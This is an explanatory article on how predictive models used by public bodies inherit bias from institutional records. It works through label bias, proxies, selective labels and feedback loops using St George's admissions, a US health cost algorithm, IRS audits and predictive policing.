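# How Predictive Models in Public Services Inherit Institutional Bias, and How Explanations Can Expose It

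## How does an institution's past enter a predictive model?

Predictive models in public services are statistical programs that use a public body's records on a person to estimate how likely some outcome is. Tax offices use them to choose whom to audit, employment offices to identify job seekers who may be out of work for a long time, and child protection agencies to screen reports of abuse. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) lists these uses alongside fraud detection, policing and public health. The models learn from administrative data, which are the records an institution makes in the course of its work, such as claims, investigations, arrests and case notes. If an institution has treated some groups worse than others, its records contain the results of that treatment, and a model that learns from them can base its risk scores on those results.

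The problem is older than machine learning. In the 1970s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applications. Three-quarters of applicants were rejected at this stage, while about 70 per cent of those who reached an interview received an offer. Franglen studied how he and his fellow assessors graded the forms and wrote rules to imitate them, hoping to save labour and reduce inconsistencies between assessors. *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that by 1979 the program's gradings had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's, and that by 1982 it was doing all of the initial selection. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, reproduces the editorial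 in full.

In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three on average. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988. According to the official record, Hansard (1988), *St Georges Medical School*, a minister told Parliament four days later that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures.

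Lowry and Macpherson stressed that Franglen's rules added no bias and were "merely reflecting that already in the system". They were probably right about where the bias came from. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a later study of British selection, found that these applicants fared significantly less well at 12 of 28 medical schools, and that a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. Selectors elsewhere seem to have reacted to names too. But "merely" slightly understates the program's role. Franglen judged the program by how well it agreed with the panel, so wherever the panel had marked down a foreign name, the program counted as accurate if it did the same. And once the program did all the sifting, no assessor remained at that stage who might have read a particular form more generously.

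The student body gave little sign of this bias. About 12 per cent of St George's students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at the Westminster medical school, so the school looked better than most. Part of the explanation, according to *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), is that 37 per cent of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill their leftover places, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasians. These entrants had been good enough all along, but they got in on their exam grades after the sift had failed to select them. Detecting the bias from numbers alone would have required data on the applicants' ethnicity, which nobody collected.

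Some staff looked inside the program before 1986 and noticed rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. He was right about their source, but they made more than a marginal difference. The one advantage of having the selectors' habits in a program was that the commission could read them, which gave it firmer evidence than it could have got from a panel of assessors.

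### Learning from the files of a welfare office

Franglen worked out his rules by hand. In supervised learning, a computer derives the rules from past examples for which somebody has already filled in the answer.

A hypothetical welfare office pays housing benefit and wants to catch fraud. Its staff arrange the files from 10,000 past investigations in a table, with one row per investigation. Most columns hold features, the information the model will take as input, such as the number of missed appointments. The last column holds the label, the recorded outcome the model will learn to predict, which here is whether fraud was found. During training, an algorithm starts with an arbitrary rule for turning features into a score. It then repeatedly compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the rule to reduce the errors. In the simplest kind of model, the rule is a weighted sum, much like Franglen's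 points, in which each missed appointment adds a certain amount to the score.

The office then runs the model on its current claimants and gives each a risk score, say 0.35. It sets a threshold, perhaps 0.5, based on how many investigators it has. It acts on everyone who scores at or above the threshold by sending a letter, visiting their home, or sometimes stopping their payments during the inquiry.

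*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) expresses the score as an estimate of P(Y = 1 | V = v), the probability that the label Y is "yes" for a person whose features V have the values v. In the welfare office, Y = 1 means that an investigator wrote "fraud found". The algorithm has access only to what somebody wrote down about the claimant, not to what the claimant did, and the same is true of the other columns in the data.

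| Column in the table | Earlier decision behind it |
|---|---|
| Missed appointments | A clerk fixed the hour and decided which excuses to accept |
| Changes of address | Managers decided which moves claimants must report, and a caseworker decided whether to log them |
| Needs an interpreter | A caseworker judged how well the claimant spoke |
| Anonymous tips | A neighbour chose to phone, and a clerk chose to file the call |
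| Previous investigations | An earlier manager chose whom to check |
| Fraud found (the label) | An investigator decided that an undeclared sum was deceit and not a mistake |

Even a date of birth, which is close to a plain fact, is in the model only because somebody decided to record it and use it. The rows also depend on past decisions, since a claimant appears in the table only because an official once opened an investigation.

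An investigator's habit can become a weight in the model. Suppose two claimants each failed to declare £300 from a cousin. One explains the money fluently, and the investigator records a mistake. The other explains it badly through a telephone interpreter, and the investigator records fraud. Their rows differ in the interpreter column and in the label. If this happens often enough across the 10,000 files, the algorithm will reduce its errors by giving the interpreter column a positive weight, and every future claimant who needs an interpreter will start with a higher score. This can happen without anyone at the office asking for it, and without a column for ethnic origin in the table.

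### Where the bias gets in

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories, work that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places at the beginning of algorithmic bias as an academic field. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, such as a database that cuts off long surnames. Emergent bias arises in use, as when an office keeps running a model after the benefit rules have changed. St George's is a clear case of preexisting bias. The category identifies where the bias came from but not how it reaches a score. In a table like the welfare office's, there are four places to look for that route.

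One way is through the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. Public bodies often cannot observe the outcome they care about, so they predict a recorded substitute. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that these substitutes often capture the institution's response rather than the underlying condition. Their example is using admission to intensive care to measure the severity of a COVID-19 case, when admission also depends on how many beds are free. Label bias occurs when the gap between the recorded outcome and the real one differs between groups.

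An institution's past also enters a model through the selection of cases. Courts learn whether a defendant would have been re-arrested only if a judge released that defendant, and banks learn about repayment only from people who got a loan, so the training data leave out everyone else. Past decisions can also alter the outcomes of the people who do appear. Suppose an employment office used to give one group of job seekers extra help, and the help led them to find jobs quickly. A model trained on the office's records will rate that group as low-risk. If the office then withdraws the help because of those scores, the scores will understate the group's risk, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues explain.

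An institution's past can also enter through the model's features. Some features measure one group less well than another. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of credit histories, which count only loans from formal banks and so miss repayments in immigrant communities that historically lent informally. Other features are proxies, which carry information about a protected characteristic (a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination), as surname and birthplace did at St George's.

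Finally, even a complete and accurate table reflects the society in which people live. Mitchell and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a perfect measure of crime. The data would have no statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect social conditions and choices about what to define as a crime. The researcher Paola Lopez similarly distinguishes socio-technical bias, where inequality makes the data misdescribe reality, from societal bias, where the data correctly describe an unequal reality.

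These routes do not matter equally. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give some idea of their relative importance. They altered the training data in seven datasets, five tabular and two of medical images. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, switched some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened proxies, the features that reveal group membership. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Missing members did less harm than the research literature usually assumes, while label bias combined with proxies could be far more damaging.

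The interpreter example has the same combination of a label that carries the unequal judgement and a proxy that lets the model identify the people it applies to. The untouched test data included records of re-offending and credit risk, which have biases of their own, so the experiment shows the effect of adding bias to a dataset but not how much was there before. Still, it counts against the common remedy of collecting more data on a minority. If an office responds to complaints this way and the same investigators label the new files, it will mostly collect more of the same judgements.

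### Measuring the difference between two groups

Whether a model treats groups unequally depends on the measure, and researchers use several that are easy to mix up. All of them come from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by whether the model flagged them and whether they really had the outcome. Suppose the welfare office's model gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1, the office flags everyone with 0.6, and we know every claimant's true outcome. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

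| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, fraud (true positives) | 60 | 240 |
| Flagged, no fraud (false positives) | 40 | 160 |
| Not flagged, fraud (false negatives) | 90 | 60 |
| Not flagged, no fraud (true negatives) | 810 | 540 |
| All claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. It is 15 per cent in group A (150 of 1,000) and 30 per cent in group B (300 of 1,000).

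Statistical parity means that a model flags the same share of each group. This model flags 10 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, so it lacks statistical parity.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. It is about 5 per cent in group A (40 of 850 honest claimants) and about 23 per cent in group B (160 of 700).

The false discovery rate is the share of the people the model flags who do not have the outcome. It is 40 per cent in both groups, with 40 of the 100 people flagged in group A and 160 of the 400 flagged in group B not having the outcome.

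Calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. This model is calibrated because, in each group, 60 per cent of people with a score of 0.6 committed fraud, and 10 per cent of those with a score of 0.1 did.

So the office is right that a score means the same thing for everyone and that, in each group, 40 per cent of its investigators' visits go to honest people. But the model is also nearly five times as likely to flag an honest claimant in group B as one in group A. Mitchell and colleagues associate the false discovery rate with the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who knows only the model's output, and the false positive rate with that of the people under assessment. They also review proofs that this conflict arises whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, because a model cannot then be calibrated and also have equal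 error rates in both groups. Statistical parity ignores the outcome, so it appeals to people who distrust the label.

In practice, the office would not have the whole table, because it investigates only the people it flags. It can fill in the first two rows and calculate the false discovery rate. The other two rows cover people nobody checked, and without them the office cannot calculate the false positive rate, the figure that matters most to honest claimants.

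Even the first two rows are accurate only if the investigators' verdicts are. Suppose that 80 of the 240 cases recorded as fraud among flagged claimants in group B were honest mistakes, of a kind that investigators treat as mistakes in group A. The actual false discovery rate in group B would be 240 of 400, or 60 per cent, but the office's files would still show 40 per cent.

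## What happens when a model is trained to predict the wrong outcome?

A model trained on those investigators' verdicts learns to predict verdicts, which may not match the fraud that the office wants to find. Let Y* be the outcome the institution cares about, Y the label in its records, and G a person's group. There is label bias if, for some value y,

E[Y | Y* = y, G = A] ≠ E[Y | Y* = y, G = B].

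People with the same true outcome get different labels on average, depending on their group. An error that is the same for everyone does much less harm. If a hospital's records understated every patient's illness by a third, the records would still rank the patients correctly, and the hospital could correct for the error by lowering its threshold.

Suppose a health service has extra nursing support for its sickest patients. It cannot observe need directly, so it trains a model to predict how much it will spend on each patient next year and offers the support to anyone whose predicted spending is $6,000 or more. Groups A and B are equally sick, with need spread evenly from 0 to 10 in each group. But the service spends $1,000 per unit of need in group A and only $700 in group B, perhaps because group B lives further from the clinics. A patient in group A therefore qualifies at a need of 6 (6,000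 ÷ 1,000), while a patient in group B qualifies only at about 8.6 (6,000 ÷ 700). As a result, the service admits 40 per cent of group A and about 14 per cent of group B.

The usual checks would miss this problem because the model predicts spending perfectly and is calibrated in both groups. For the same reason, more data or a better algorithm wouldn't change the result. But the choice of features can. If need were the only feature and the groups were the same size, the model would predict $850 per unit of need for everybody, and both groups would get support at a need of about 7.1. Adding last year's spending as a feature would separate the groups again, because that spending is lower for people who get less care for the same illness.

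### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Something similar happened in American hospitals. Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely study them properly, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had one widely used algorithm's inputs and scores, the outcome it was trained to predict, and data on the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

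The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had 26.3 per cent more. Measurements that depend less on a doctor's judgement also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

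The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients had lower medical costs than equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, such as poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Their own data don't show how much each reason contributes, but any of them would lower the costs used as the label.

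The groups' overall figures don't reveal the bias, and might even suggest the opposite one. Black patients had higher average costs than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) and slightly higher scores. They made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of the patients above the 97th percentile. However, they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, so the gap in scores should have been larger.

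Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This is a benchmark more than a forecast, because the simulation used the patients' actual health in the year, which no hospital could know in advance.

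### Changing the label

A more realistic test is to train new models on other labels. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models with the same features and method, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows the results for the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores in data not used for training. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
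|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the group it selected. The new group accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending but considerably more of the illness among its patients. Judging by overall accuracy alone, a data scientist could reasonably have defended any of the three labels.

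The doctors knew their patients and had a say in who joined, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. A lottery filling the same number of places at each score level would have made it 18.3 per cent, a difference that Obermeyer and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level, it would have been 26.9 per cent.

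After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the features and training procedure the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was likely because the new label included health, which the test measured. But the size of the reduction is impressive, given that the remedy needed no special fairness technique and did not use race as a feature.

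Cost was a reasonable label to choose, because the programmes exist partly to save money and insurers' claims data record cost well. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. If saving money were the only aim, Y and Y* would be the same and there would be no label bias to correct. Illness is also an imperfect label. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that have been diagnosed, so it may still understate illness among people who see doctors less. The programmes should arguably go to the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest patients.

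### Choosing which unpaid tax to look for

In one case at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), changing the outcome a model is trained to predict reverses the direction of the racial disparity in audits. The case concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to low- and middle-income workers, which is larger for those with children. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024).

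The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate it. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a taxpayer is Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood:

P(Black | name, area) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(area | Black) × P(Black).

Suppose a taxpayer has a first name that is four times as common among Black people as among others, has a surname that is twice as common, and lives in a neighbourhood where residence is three times as common. Together these multiply the odds that the taxpayer is Black by 24, raising the probability from 12.2 per cent, the Black share of the population, to about 77 per cent. The method treats names and neighbourhoods as independent within each race, which is probably not quite true. Still, when Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, where people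 state their own race, the estimated probabilities were reasonably accurate.

They then calculated the audit gap in two ways. The first, a weighted average, counts the taxpayer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It gives audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This is probably too low, because in the North Carolina data Black taxpayers were audited more than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second, a regression of audits on that probability, gives a gap of 1.34 points. This is probably too high, because names and neighbourhoods are also correlated with income and other things that affect audits. The true gap should lie between the two, which would mean the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

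Part of the reason is that Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. According to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, Black taxpayers made 21 per cent of EITC claims and faced 43 per cent of EITC audits.

A largely automated process selects these returns, and race is not among its inputs. Its main programme looks for people who claimed refundable credits they were not entitled to. People can also underpay in other ways. A self-employed person, for example, can hide income, which reduces the tax due and may also bring in a credit. Elzayn and colleagues simulated what would happen if the IRS looked for all unpaid tax instead. They used 71,878 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, because ordinary audits reveal errors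 only on the returns the IRS chose to check. They ranked the EITC claimants in this sample by wrongly claimed refundable credits and, separately, by total unpaid tax, then simulated auditing the top 1.45 per cent of each ranking, which is about the real audit rate. In the table, "actual" means a ranking by what the random audits found, and "predicted" means a ranking by a model that used only information the IRS would have before an audit.

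| Target | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Real audits in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All unpaid tax, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting by overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the real gap, while selecting by all unpaid tax reverses it, because the two targets pick out different people. Credit errors often concern children. A claimant must have the right relationship to the child and live with them for more than half the year, and an unmarried partner who helps to support a child often cannot claim for them. In random audits, roughly 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns had an error about dependants, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues did not investigate why,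 but they point to lower marriage rates among Black Americans as a likely factor. These errors can cost the government only as much as the credits are worth. The tax lost through hidden business income has no such limit, and the EITC claimants who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

If the true outcome Y* is all unpaid tax and the label Y is overclaimed credits, the label captures a larger share of what Black claimants owe than of what others owe. The IRS might reply that it wants to find overclaimed credits, because around a quarter of EITC payments are improper. The target would then be a policy choice rather than a faulty label, but the IRS would have to defend it on its merits, because Congress does not require the agency to put credits ahead of other unpaid tax. The choice would also not explain the whole gap. With the same target, the gap was 1.08 points when the ranking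 used actual overclaims and 1.75 points when it used predictions, so prediction errors widened it. One possible source of these errors is the birth records the IRS uses to check claims, which lacked the father's identity for 53.6 per cent of children on Black claimants' returns and 36.9 per cent of children on others' returns.

Another choice is whether to predict the chance of any error or the amount of money at stake. The IRS has historically used the first kind of model, a classifier for misreporting, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). Such a model appeals to an office that wants to avoid fruitless audits. In an earlier version of the audit study, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) listed minimising the "no-change rate", the share of audits that change nothing, among the policies that tend to raise audit rates for Black taxpayers. Their later results were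 mixed. Training models to predict whether an audit would find an error of at least $100, instead of predicting the dollar amount, increased the disparity when the target was all unpaid tax but reduced it when the target was overclaimed credits. Since the IRS was focused on overclaimed credits, a preference for predicting any error does not seem to explain the disparity.

Changing the target would be harder for the IRS than it was for the health algorithm's manufacturer. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, which the agency can mostly check by mail. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that if the IRS changed the target but did the same number of audits, examining EITC returns would cost almost ten times as much, though the audits would find enough extra unpaid tax to more than cover the increase.

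In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings, which its own work had confirmed, and reported initial changes to how it selects EITC cases. Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants* reports that the agency also planned to cut postal audits of refundable credits substantially in fiscal 2024. It has since lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. These losses probably make the expensive audits of business income harder to expand. In *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, Hood (2026) found that audits still fell mostly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. It is unclear whether the racial gap has narrowed.

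### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Six of the 20 most important features in Elzayn and colleagues' model of overclaimed credits had a markedly uneven distribution by race. When the researchers retrained the model without those six, it performed about as well at the real audit rate, and the racial gap was substantially smaller.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that when the label differs from the true outcome, adding a feature can make predictions of the true outcome worse even though it improves predictions of the label. This contradicts a common belief among people who build models that an extra feature cannot hurt. They reason that an informative feature will improve the predictions and that the algorithm will give a useless one little weight.

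Let X be the features already in the model and Z the extra one. One model predicts the label from X and Z together, and the other from X alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that, if Z enters the prediction linearly, leaving it out gives better predictions of Y* (or at least no worse ones) whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y*, Z | X) have opposite signs.

Cov(Y, Z | X) is positive if, among people with the same X, those with a higher Z tend to have a higher label. Training then gives Z a positive weight. If the true outcome tends to be lower for those with a higher Z among them, the model adjusts its predictions in the wrong direction and would do better without the adjustment. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, more information helps.

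Let g be the weight that Z gets from training on the label, and g* the weight that would best predict the true outcome. Including Z is harmful if g and g* have opposite signs, but it can also be harmful if they have the same sign. In the simple case where both weights are constant, including Z changes the average squared error by (g² − 2gg*) times the variance of Z given X. So if g is positive, Z makes the predictions worse whenever g* is less than half of g.

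Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is a court that wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. The court has data only on arrests. Let Z be the level of policing in the defendant's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ past and future criminal behaviour, and A₀ and A₁ past and future arrests. Their model is

B₀ = βZ + noise, B₁ = βZ + noise,

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise, A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise.

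Here α is the effect of policing on arrests, β the effect of the neighbourhood on behaviour, and γ the effect of behaviour on arrests. The noise terms in B₀ and B₁ have covariance δ, because people who offended before are more likely to offend again. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. The label is A₁, the true outcome is B₁, and the court already knows A₀.

If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, so that β = 0, the two covariances are

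Cov(A₁, Z | A₀) = α(1 − α² − γ²δ), which is positive, and

Cov(B₁, Z | A₀) = −αγδ, which is negative.

The sign is negative, even though the neighbourhood does not affect behaviour here, because it takes fewer offences to collect the same number of arrests where there are more police. If two defendants each have three past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes and will probably commit fewer in future. But that defendant is more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests gives them the higher score.

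Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 in their simulation. With β = 0, the covariances are 0.31 for arrests and −0.064 for behaviour. Dividing each by 0.84, the variance of Z given A₀, gives a best weight of 0.37 for predicting arrests and −0.08 for predicting behaviour. By the rule about half the weight, the neighbourhood is worth including only once β reaches about 0.38, so in this model it would have to affect behaviour almost as strongly as it directly affects arrests.

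Real courts do not know β. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model on age and past arrests and another that also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. The data included real rearrests, but nobody records undetected crime, so the researchers simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better when they assumed people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the model with location did better when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest records do not show which assumption is right, so choosing the features requires some outside knowledge of how police and offenders behave.

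Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check their health care result against a measure closer to the true outcome. They used the synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, the same flawed label as before. One used all 150 available predictors, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. For any number of places in the programme, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and enrolled more Black patients. Leaving out past spending has a similar effect in the $6,000 threshold example, bringing the two groups' entry points back together.

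An institution that cannot get a better label may therefore still be able to improve its model by removing features that are only weakly related to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest identifying these features by measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people. A sample too small to train a model on may be large enough to test whether a feature helps.

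## What happens when the institution decided who appears in the data?

Even a label that is always right can mislead a model if the institution chose whom to check. Suppose the welfare office's investigators stop making mistakes, so that "fraud found" always means fraud. The office serves two districts, North and South, and 10 per cent of the claimants in each commit fraud. Last year it checked 200 randomly chosen claimants in North but only 50 in South, perhaps because North is closer to the office.

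| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claimants committing fraud | 100 | 100 |
| Claimants checked | 200 | 50 |
| Frauds found | 20 | 5 |
| Fraud rate if unchecked people count as clean | 2% | 0.5% |
| Fraud rate among checked people only | 10% | 10% |

The office has to decide what to do with the 1,750 people it never checked. If it records them as clean, fraud looks four times as common in North, and a model trained on these records will give people there higher scores. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this kind of label as

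Y = Z × Y*,

where Y* is 1 if the person committed fraud, and Z is 1 if the office checked them. With random checks, the recorded rate is the share of people checked times the true rate, which in North is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. Comparing the model's scores with the same records would not reveal the error, because 2 per cent of North's claimants really do have "fraud found" in their files.

*Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) uses welfare records in which the label is 1 for people who received a demand to repay benefits and 0 for everyone else. The paper acknowledges that some people labelled 0 should be labelled 1.

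The office could instead train the model only on the people it checked. The training data would then have selective labels, meaning outcomes known only for the people an institution chose to investigate, treat or release. This solves the problem in the example, where both districts show the true rate of 10 per cent, but only because the office picked people at random within each district. Investigators usually pick people for a reason.

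### Tips and themed checks

Suppose the office has two groups of claimants, A and B, and 10 per cent of each commit fraud. It checks 100 random people from each group and finds 10 frauds in each. It also receives 100 tips, all about people in group B, who mostly live in crowded blocks where neighbours see who comes and goes. Investigators follow up every tip and find 40 more frauds. The files show fraud in 10 per cent of checks on group A (10 of 100) and 25 per cent of checks on group B (50 of 200). A model trained on them will treat belonging to group B, or having a feature that indicates it, as a sign of fraud, and will raise the scores of everyone in group B, including people nobody has reported.

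A themed check can do the same. If the office spends a year investigating market traders with unexplained bank deposits, it will find a lot of fraud. If most of those traders belong to group B, the check will make the whole group look riskier.

If the files recorded why each check began and the model could use that information, it could attribute the extra fraud to the tip or the deposits, and the false link would disappear. More generally, training on selective labels is safe under two conditions. First, among people with the same recorded features, those the office checked must be no more likely to have committed fraud than those it didn't, which statisticians call "conditional missingness at random". Second, every kind of person must have had some chance of a check, which they call "overlap". The first condition fails whenever officials act on something that isn't in the data, such as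 a defendant's manner at a bail hearing. This is a risk for any office that trains a model on past investigations, as the Dutch city of Rotterdam did for its welfare fraud model.

More data on each person may not help much. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines 83,311 referrals to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with over 800 variables for each. The data show whether a child was placed outside the home within 730 days, but only if a call worker sent the case for investigation. Even that many variables may leave out what the worker heard in the caller's voice. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies with similar gaps in medical testing, policing and financial auditing.

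Checking one group too often can make it look riskier or safer, depending on how the institution treats the people it didn't check. If it counts them as clean, extra checks on group B add recorded frauds and raise the group's apparent risk. If it leaves them out of the data, and its extra checks on group B rest on weak suspicions, most of those checks will find nothing and the group will look safer than it would otherwise. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) likewise found in its experiments that inaccurate labels harmed the disadvantaged group when they raised its apparent fraud rate and helped it when they lowered that rate.

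### How a feedback loop works

The problem can persist if the office uses the model to plan next year's checks. Suppose it counts unchecked people as having committed no fraud and divides its 250 checks in proportion to recorded fraud. It will again send 200 to North and 50 to South and find about 20 frauds in North and 5 in South, so the new records will seem to confirm the old ones. If it instead sends all 250 checks to North, the district with the higher score, it will find about 25 frauds there, and South will look free of fraud because the office checked nobody there.

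Researchers have studied these loops most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. PredPol, one of the first companies to sell such software in the United States, divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and tells officers which ones to patrol on each shift. Almost 60 US cities used it by 2015, according to Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023). Its published formula, which comes from the study of earthquakes and their aftershocks, gives square i at time t the score

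λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tₖ)).

Here μᵢ is the square's usual crime rate, and the sum runs over the times tₖ of past crimes recorded there. Each recorded crime raises the score by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. So if a patrol records a crime that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, the same square becomes more likely to get a patrol the next day.

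*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes this process with a simple urn model. In the model, a police force has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B.

1. The urn starts with one red ball for each crime already recorded in A and one black ball for each crime recorded in B.
2. Each day, the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back.
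3. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in A or λ_B in B, which are the true crime rates.
4. If the officer finds one, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

Ensign and colleagues found that when the two crime rates are equal, the officer's visits generally don't end up in proportion to crime. The long-run share of visits to A is a random draw from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls at the start, so it doesn't depend on the crime rate. With one ball of each colour, every split of the officer's time is equally likely. With 20 red balls and 5 black ones, as in the welfare office's records, A gets 80 per cent of the visits on average, however long the process runs, even though the neighbourhoods are identical.

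When the crime rates differ, the share of visits going to the neighbourhood with more crime eventually approaches 100 per cent. Suppose the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of balls. The first new ball is black with probability 0.11 ÷ 0.21, or 52.4 per cent, which is also the share of visits B should get. But as black balls build up, the officer goes to B more often and finds more crime there, which adds more black balls.

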